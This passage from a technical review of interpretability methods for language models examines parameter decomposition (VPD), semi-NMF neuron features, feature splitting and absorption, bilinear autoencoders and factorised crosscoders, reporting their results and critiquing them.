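The latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a penalty to discourage subcomponents from merging unrelated functions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, had seen subcomponents that served two unrelated purposes, depending on the sign of their input. The penalty grows slightly faster than the number of positions where a subcomponent is important. For one that is fully important at $n$ positions, it is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. Leaving out the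 constant factor, the penalty is about 1,530 for a merged subcomponent fully important at 200 positions, and about 1,332 in total for two separate ones fully important at 100 positions each.

VPD also searches for the combination of deletions that damages the output most, instead of relying only on random deletions. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the largest anyone had fully decomposed in this way. They gave its 24 weight matrices a total of 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these were important at each position in a text.

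The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all the subcomponents the loss was 2.72, and with random deletions it was 2.84. Keeping only the subcomponents that VPD marked as at all important raised it to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The important subcomponents therefore preserve much of the model's behaviour but lose a good deal of what it learned later.

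The adversarial results are worse. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful deletions, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, even though the search could weaken each subcomponent only as far as VPD had marked it unimportant. The decomposition therefore fails the strict definition, which requires any combination of unimportant parts to be dispensable.

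Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, and a simple calculation shows why one might agree. Suppose 10,000 unimportant subcomponents each change an output by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards. Deleting a random amount of each typically changes the output by about 0.03, but an adversary who deletes only the upward ones changes it by 5. An adversary can therefore break a decomposition whose errors are harmless on ordinary inputs. It is hard to decide how much robustness is enough, because subcomponents that matter only in combination still affect the output.

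VPD also gave a better trade-off between sparsity and loss than transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer with a larger, sparsely active one. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both on the same range of objectives, although VPD's results depended less on the choice of objective.

The subcomponents are often interpretable. In the second layer, one pair in the attention weights detects "it" followed by a form of "to be", and many attention subcomponents extend across several heads. The team also used the decomposition to manually edit the weights involved in predicting emotions. They describe this as a proof of concept, but editing the weights tests whether a component has a separate function more directly than reading the texts that activate it.

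## Factors of language-model activations

Sparse autoencoders learn their directions from scratch, so a latent doesn't show which neurons produced it. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) instead factorises the activations of MLP neurons directly, so each feature is a group of neurons.

### Features as groups of neurons

Neurons in language models often have negative activations, which rules out ordinary NMF. Semi-non-negative factorisation, the form that PandA used for image generators, constrains the signs of only one factor. Let $A$ hold the activations of $d$ neurons at $n$ tokens, with one column per token. Then

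$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, with a positive or negative weight for every neuron, and the matching row of $Y$ gives how strongly the feature is active on each token. A feature $z$ adds the direction $W_{\text{out}}z$ to the residual stream, where $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix that maps neuron activations to the layer's output. A researcher can therefore describe a feature by its neurons, by the tokens on which it is active, or by the words it promotes.

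The algorithm updates $Z$ and $Y$ in turn, and at each step it keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in every column of $Z$. An MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so a feature can use about 143 of them, and its Hoyer density over neurons can't exceed about 0.09. The algorithm therefore guarantees that features are localised in neurons, whatever the data. Shafran and colleagues' steering results are more informative. When they let each feature use 10% of the neurons, steering scores were slightly lower in all five layers they tested.

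Without this limit, the factors would never be unique. Take two features $z_1$ and $z_2$ with coefficient rows $y_1$ and $y_2$. For any $t\ge0$,

$$z_1y_1+z_2y_2=z_1\,(y_1+t\,y_2)+(z_2-t\,z_1)\,y_2$$

and the new coefficients are still non-negative. In ordinary NMF, this change can fail because $z_2-tz_1$ may have negative entries, but here they are allowed. Three ways of starting the algorithm gave similar average scores, but Shafran and colleagues don't report whether they gave the same features.

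*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) limits the coefficients instead of the neurons. It encourages each input to use few features, on the grounds that any one sample contains few concepts. The two constraints can favour different factors, as with Hoyer's faces.

### Detecting and steering concepts

For the main tests, Shafran and colleagues fitted 100 features to the activations on 200 sentences, which a language model had written to illustrate 20 concepts. They then prompted a language model to describe each feature from the tokens that used it most, and to write five new sentences that matched the description and five that did not. A sentence's similarity to a feature is that of its most similar token. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average similarity for the matching sentences to the average for the others.

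More than 75% of the features scored above zero, whereas about half would have done so if the descriptions were irrelevant. The average score in Llama was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. If these are natural logarithms, the typical ratios are about 20, 2.2 and 1.6, so separation is much weaker in most of the network than in the first layer. Some first-layer features may just recognise a word.

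These scores were comparable to those of large public sparse autoencoders and better than those of autoencoders with 100 latents trained on the same sentences. The small autoencoders were at a disadvantage because Shafran and colleagues struggled to find settings that avoided both dense and permanently inactive latents. The test also compares directions by cosine similarity, so it ignores the threshold that normally decides whether an autoencoder latent is active.

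The steering test amplified one feature while the model continued the words "I think that". It used seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations for each. A language model rated every continuation from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and each feature was scored by its best result. The semi-NMF features scored higher than the autoencoder features in every layer tested. They also often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

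The absolute scores were low. In Llama, the average combined score for concept and fluency ranged from 0.10 to 0.45 out of a possible 2. In later layers, the descriptions also came from the words that a feature's output promotes, so adding the feature should favour its concept almost by definition. All the methods had this advantage, so the comparison between them is more useful than the absolute scores. But each unsupervised method was tested on the concepts it had found, and some concepts may be easier to steer towards than others.

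It is also unclear how well the method scales. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes semi-NMF as competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but notes that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited. One obstacle is memory, because the algorithm stores a coefficient for every feature at every token. The experiments in *DUNE* (2026) used only 400,000 tokens for semi-NMF to stay within GPU limits. Targeted uses need less data. For example, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) factorises activations on texts about a single concept and on neutral texts, then edits the MLP weights to erase the features specific to that concept.

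### Weekdays and shared neurons

Shafran and colleagues found features for the seven days of the week in GPT-2 and compared the strongest neurons in each. All seven shared a core group, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core group in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. In the other two cases, Thursday's neurons raised Wednesday's score and Saturday's neurons raised Sunday's.

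This is the best evidence in the paper that groups of neurons have separate functions. It also shows that the original features were not the smallest separable parts, since a Monday feature contains both "day of the week" and "Monday in particular". Write the Monday feature as $c+m$ and the Tuesday feature as $c+u$, where $c$ is the shared core. The same activations then have at least three descriptions:

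$$\begin{aligned}(c+m)\,y_M+(c+u)\,y_T&=(c+m)(y_M+y_T)+(u-m)\,y_T\\&=c\,(y_M+y_T)+m\,y_M+u\,y_T\end{aligned}$$

The second has one feature for both days and another for the difference between them. If the core is larger than Monday's exclusive group, $u-m$ uses fewer neurons than $c+u$, so the limit on neurons doesn't rule it out. The third separates the functions found through the interventions, but needs an extra feature.

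### Splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders can also learn either general or specific features. In feature splitting, one latent of a small autoencoder corresponds to several more specific latents of a larger one. For example, latents for Python and JavaScript might replace a latent for programming.

Feature absorption, which Chanin et al. described in 2024, is harder to notice. Suppose the activation for "dog" is $a+d$, where $a$ is a direction for animals in general and $d$ is specific to dogs. An autoencoder with latents for $a$ and $d$ needs both to reconstruct it. If the second latent has direction $a+d$ instead, that latent can reconstruct the activation by itself, and the animal latent can stay at zero. Training for sparsity favours this version. The animal latent then fires on cats and horses but not on dogs, although a description based on its strongest examples would probably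 just be "animals".

Dooms and Gauderis point out that splitting and absorption change how latents combine. For example, deleting the animal latent doesn't fully delete the concept of animals, because the dog latent contains part of that concept. The latents may each be monosemantic, but they are not disentangled, meaning that their functions are not separable.

Shafran and colleagues reversed feature splitting by factorising the features themselves into fewer and fewer features, from 400 to 50. Features for specific days merged into features for parts of the week, and then into a general day feature. They argue that splitting may therefore reflect how the model combines neurons, and need not be a by-product of training an autoencoder.

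To test this, they compared the words that parent and child features promoted. In Llama, a parent's top 50 words included 46% of its children's top ten, compared with 5% for randomly chosen features. The figures for Gemma-2-2B were 37% and 0%. However, the second factorisation writes every child as a non-negative combination of parents, so a parent and its children should have similar directions by construction, unlike random features. A control using features with equally similar directions would show how much of the overlap comes from a hierarchy in the model.

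### Reconstructing products of activations

All the features so far are single directions. Dooms and Gauderis used latents that can describe curved shapes as well. For an activation vector $x$, latent $j$ of their bilinear autoencoder is

$$f_j(x)=(l_j\cdot x)(r_j\cdot x)=x^{\top}l_jr_j^{\top}x$$

where $l_j$ and $r_j$ are learned vectors. This is a quadratic form of rank one, like a hidden unit of a bilinear layer. The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries in $x$, not $x$ itself. If $X$ is the list of these products and row $j$ of $B$ holds the entries of $l_jr_j^{\top}$, then

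$$f=BX,\qquad \hat X=B^{\top}BX$$

The main experiments used layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024 activations per token. That gives about a million products, which 16,384 latents have to summarise. Writing out all the products would be slow, but the error only requires dot products:

$$\lVert\hat X-X\rVert^2=f^{\top}(BB^{\top})f-2f^{\top}f+X^{\top}X$$

The entry of $BB^{\top}$ for latents $j$ and $k$ is $(l_j\cdot l_k)(r_j\cdot r_k)$, so the algorithm never has to construct the million products.

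The latents have no ReLU, so any weighted sum of them is also a quadratic form, and its eigenvectors show which directions it uses. However, $x$ and $-x$ always give the same latents because their products are the same. A latent can still distinguish opposite values along one direction if it multiplies them by the values along another direction where the activations are always positive.

Reconstructing products may also make it harder to separate concepts. If an activation is a sum of 20 concept directions, its products contain 20 squares and 190 pairs of different concepts. A latent might then represent a pair of concepts that often occur together instead of a single concept.

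### Sparsity and order

Many autoencoders encourage sparsity by penalising the sum of the absolute activations. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking every activation, and some latents end up permanently at zero. The Hoyer density penalty that Dooms and Gauderis use avoids this, because scaling down a latent's activations doesn't change its density. The penalty falls when the latent responds to fewer tokens.

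Increasing the penalty from zero to a moderate level reduced the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without making reconstruction worse. The penalty is designed to lower density, so the lower density is not evidence that the latents are meaningful. The unchanged error shows that both dense and sparse latents can reconstruct the activations well. At the highest penalty, about 2% of the latents were still active on many tokens, which suggests that some structure in the activations is difficult to describe sparsely.

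This penalty also rewards absorption. Suppose an animal latent responds equally to eight of 64 tokens, including "dog". Its density is 0.26, and falls to 0.24 if it stops responding to "dog".

A second addition puts the latents in order of importance. Training adds up the reconstruction errors obtained from the first latent alone, the first two, the first three and so on:

$$\sum_k w_k\,\bigl\lVert B^{\top}(f_1,\dots,f_k,0,\dots,0)-X\bigr\rVert^2$$

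With equal weights $w_k$, the first latent contributes to every term and the last to only one. The autoencoder then reconstructs better from a few latents, as a truncated SVD would, but slightly worse from the full set. The dense latents move to the front, which makes it easier to choose which latents to inspect first.

Across most layers, the bilinear autoencoders reconstructed the products better than a standard autoencoder that keeps 50 latents per token. Because the two have different targets, Dooms and Gauderis converted squared error in the activations to squared error in the products. For vectors of length 1, an error of $s$ becomes $2s-s^2/2$, so 0.2 becomes 0.38. But all the bilinear latents could contribute to each reconstruction. When Dooms and Gauderis kept only the largest latents in a bilinear version, they needed more than 500 per token for a competitive reconstruction.

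### The same reconstruction from different latents

Two bilinear autoencoders can be compared exactly from their weights, using the matrix $B^{\top}B$ that maps products to their reconstruction. Autoencoders trained from different random starts were over 99% similar, and those with similar sparsity were about 98% similar. Two random sets of 16,384 orthogonal latents would be less than 2% similar, so the data determine most of the map. Similarity dropped considerably between the densest and sparsest versions.

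The individual latents agreed much less. After matching the latents of two autoencoders as well as possible, Dooms and Gauderis measured a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6. An autoencoder compared with itself scores only 0.65 to 0.8, because its latents overlap, so the disagreement is smaller than the scores of 0.5 to 0.6 suggest.

Basis freedom explains how both results can be true. For example, the latents $x_1\cdot x_1$ and $x_1\cdot x_2$ give the same reconstruction as

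$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,x_1(x_1+x_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,x_1(x_1-x_2)$$

All four latents have rank one, so their form doesn't favour either pair, though the density penalty might. Dooms and Gauderis argue that agreement on the whole map matters more, because they can analyse any combination of latents. Their argument is reasonable if the unit of interest is a subspace, but not if each latent is supposed to be a separate feature.

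### Directions or subspaces

To find features with more than one dimension, Dooms and Gauderis added a bottleneck that forces latents to share a smaller space. They combined groups of latents that behaved similarly, used eigenvectors to find the three most important directions for each group, and projected activations onto them. In one case, the first digits of years formed a circle centred away from the origin, and in another, different senses of "new" formed a triangle.

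Shapes like these are difficult to describe with separate directions. If a model represents the time of day as a point on a unit circle, an autoencoder with $m$ evenly spaced directions and one active latent per input has a squared error of up to $\sin^2(\pi/m)$. This is 0.5 for four latents, about 0.15 for eight and 0.04 for sixteen. Larger dictionaries split the circle into shorter arcs, so the number of features reflects the size of the dictionary. Two coordinates describe every point exactly, although the axes can be rotated freely.

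The plane is therefore the better unit for describing the whole circle. Its two coordinates aren't independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. If they were independent, two separate features would be a simpler explanation. The choice also depends on the purpose. Engels and co-authors found that GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle, and Shafran and colleagues found a separate group of neurons for each day. A direction is convenient for making the model say "Monday", while rotating the plane would be the natural way to move every day forward by one.

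A subspace can have more than one meaning. Among the first four latents, which Dooms and Gauderis show without selection, one subspace has words such as "world" and "global" on one side and "believe" and "think" on the other. They suspect there is no deeper reason why the two groups share a subspace. In language models, this may be a form of superposition in which unrelated features share a plane.

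Selecting points can also create a shape. The pictures show only the quarter of the inputs that activated the combined latent most strongly. If we draw points from a standard two-dimensional normal distribution and keep the quarter furthest from the origin, they form a ring with an empty centre of radius about 1.67. Dooms and Gauderis warn that their selection can cause misleading gaps. The circle of digits is harder to explain this way, because a gap caused by quadratic latents should be symmetric around the origin. Showing that the digits appear in numerical order around the circle would be better evidence.

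They inspected about 50 candidates and chose the most interesting, but report that roughly half had some nonlinear structure. The follow-up paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, describes multi-dimensional shapes as highly prevalent and finds that combined latents consistently improve reconstruction. Neither result shows that the model uses the shapes. Dooms and Gauderis leave interventions to future work, and they say in their short summary, *Bilinear Autoencoders*, that much remains to be verified.

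### Dictionaries shared across layers

A feature can also persist through several layers of a network. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on many layers at once to find such features. Each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction for every layer. The encoder sums the contributions from all the layers to compute a single activation for each latent, and the decoder uses these to reconstruct each layer's activations.

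Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, stacked the encoder directions into a tensor with indices for activation coordinate $j$, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$. One version of their method writes this tensor as a CP decomposition:

$$E_{ji\ell}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}W_{jr}\,U_{ir}\,V_{\ell r}$$

Each term has three vectors. The column $w_r$ of $W$ is a direction in the activations, $u_r$ gives the term's weight in each latent, and $v_r$ gives its strength in each layer. For example, if latent $i$ uses only one term, with weight 2 and layer strengths $(1,1,0.5)$, its encoder vectors in the three layers are $2w_r$, $2w_r$ and $w_r$. A latent that uses several terms can change direction from layer to layer. The decoder has its own three sets of vectors.

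The main version uses a tensor ring, which is a tensor train with its ends joined. Both versions apply ReLU and a sparsity rule to the latents, so the latents have fixed axes. The rule keeps an average of 64 latents active per token.

### Gains over ordinary crosscoders

Demou and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four language models. For each of several text-classification tasks, they chose the single best latent and tested it on held-out examples. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of positive examples a latent detects with the share of its detections that are correct. Masking is a change to the training, explained below.

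| Model | Separate autoencoders | Crosscoder | CP | CP with masking | Ring | Ring with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 77.5 | 65.6 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 76.2 | 65.8 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 79.0 | 65.4 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The factorised versions clearly beat ordinary crosscoders here. But if half the examples in a task are positive, answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 66.7, so some of the lower scores may be no better than that. A high score also shows that one latent covers much of a category, which suggests less splitting, but the latent may still represent more than one concept. Demou and colleagues didn't test for splitting or absorption directly.

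Factorisation also reduced the reconstruction error. On Gemma, the CP version lowered it from 3.29 to 2.05, though separate autoencoders achieved 1.58. All the crosscoders used the same training settings, so part of the difference could be because those settings suited the ordinary crosscoder poorly. Each result comes from one training run.

Low rank probably doesn't explain the gains. For Pythia-410M, the CP version had 7,707 terms, which gave it about as many parameters as the ordinary crosscoder. A tensor with 1,024 coordinates and eight layers never needs more than $1{,}024\times8=8{,}192$ terms, so 7,707 is not much of a restriction. Sharing the vectors may instead help by changing which solutions training reaches.

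The CP form doesn't make these terms identifiable either. The k-ranks of its factor matrices can add up to at most $1{,}024+7{,}707+8=8{,}739$, far below the 15,416 that Kruskal's condition requires. With 963 terms, an eighth of the original number, the maximum is 1,934 and the requirement is 1,928, so the condition could hold. Shrinking to that size raised the CP version's reconstruction error by about 40% and more than doubled the ring's. Demou and colleagues interpret the latents, not the individual terms, so they don't need the terms to be unique.

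### Few layers or many

To measure how many layers a latent depends on, they set one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input and recorded the average relative change in the latent. If $S_\ell$ is this change for layer $\ell$, the functional coherence is

$$c=\frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}$$

With eight layers, the score ranges from 1, when only one layer matters, to 8, when all matter equally. Changes of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in three layers give a score of 2.

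For Pythia-410M, ordinary crosscoders averaged about 2, but the same formula applied to the lengths of the decoder directions gave more than 7. Demou and colleagues conclude that decoder lengths are a misleading measure of cross-layer features. The two scores also measure different things, because zeroing an input tests what a latent reads, while a decoder length shows what it reconstructs. A latent could read a feature from one layer and help reconstruct it in all eight.

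Factorisation alone left the functional score near 2, so Demou and colleagues also trained with masking, which randomly hides some layers' activations from the encoder but still requires it to reconstruct every layer. A masking rate of 5% roughly doubled the score for the ring version, and 10% raised it to about 4 for both versions. Masking an ordinary crosscoder did not have this effect. Stronger masking lowered F1 by up to 14 points. Reducing the number of terms had little effect on the functional score.

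The wider spread is largely what training rewards, because masking penalises latents that depend on one layer. The spread therefore can't show that most features in the language model naturally span many layers. A high score may also mean that no single layer matters much. If hiding any one layer changes a latent by only 1%, its score is still 8. This could happen because the layers build the feature together, or because the residual stream carries copies of it through all of them.

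Among selected examples from the ring version with masking, latents with high scores tended to represent recognisable concepts, such as US states or negative emotions, while those with low scores included digits and closing brackets. A language-model judge classified 3,319 of the latents for Gemma as semantic, compared with 405 for an ordinary crosscoder. On the two Pythia models, however, latents for surface patterns still far outnumbered semantic ones. Demou and colleagues caution that the judge isn't always reliable. They did not use it to test factorisation and masking separately, and they did not test the features' causal role by steering the language models with the latents.
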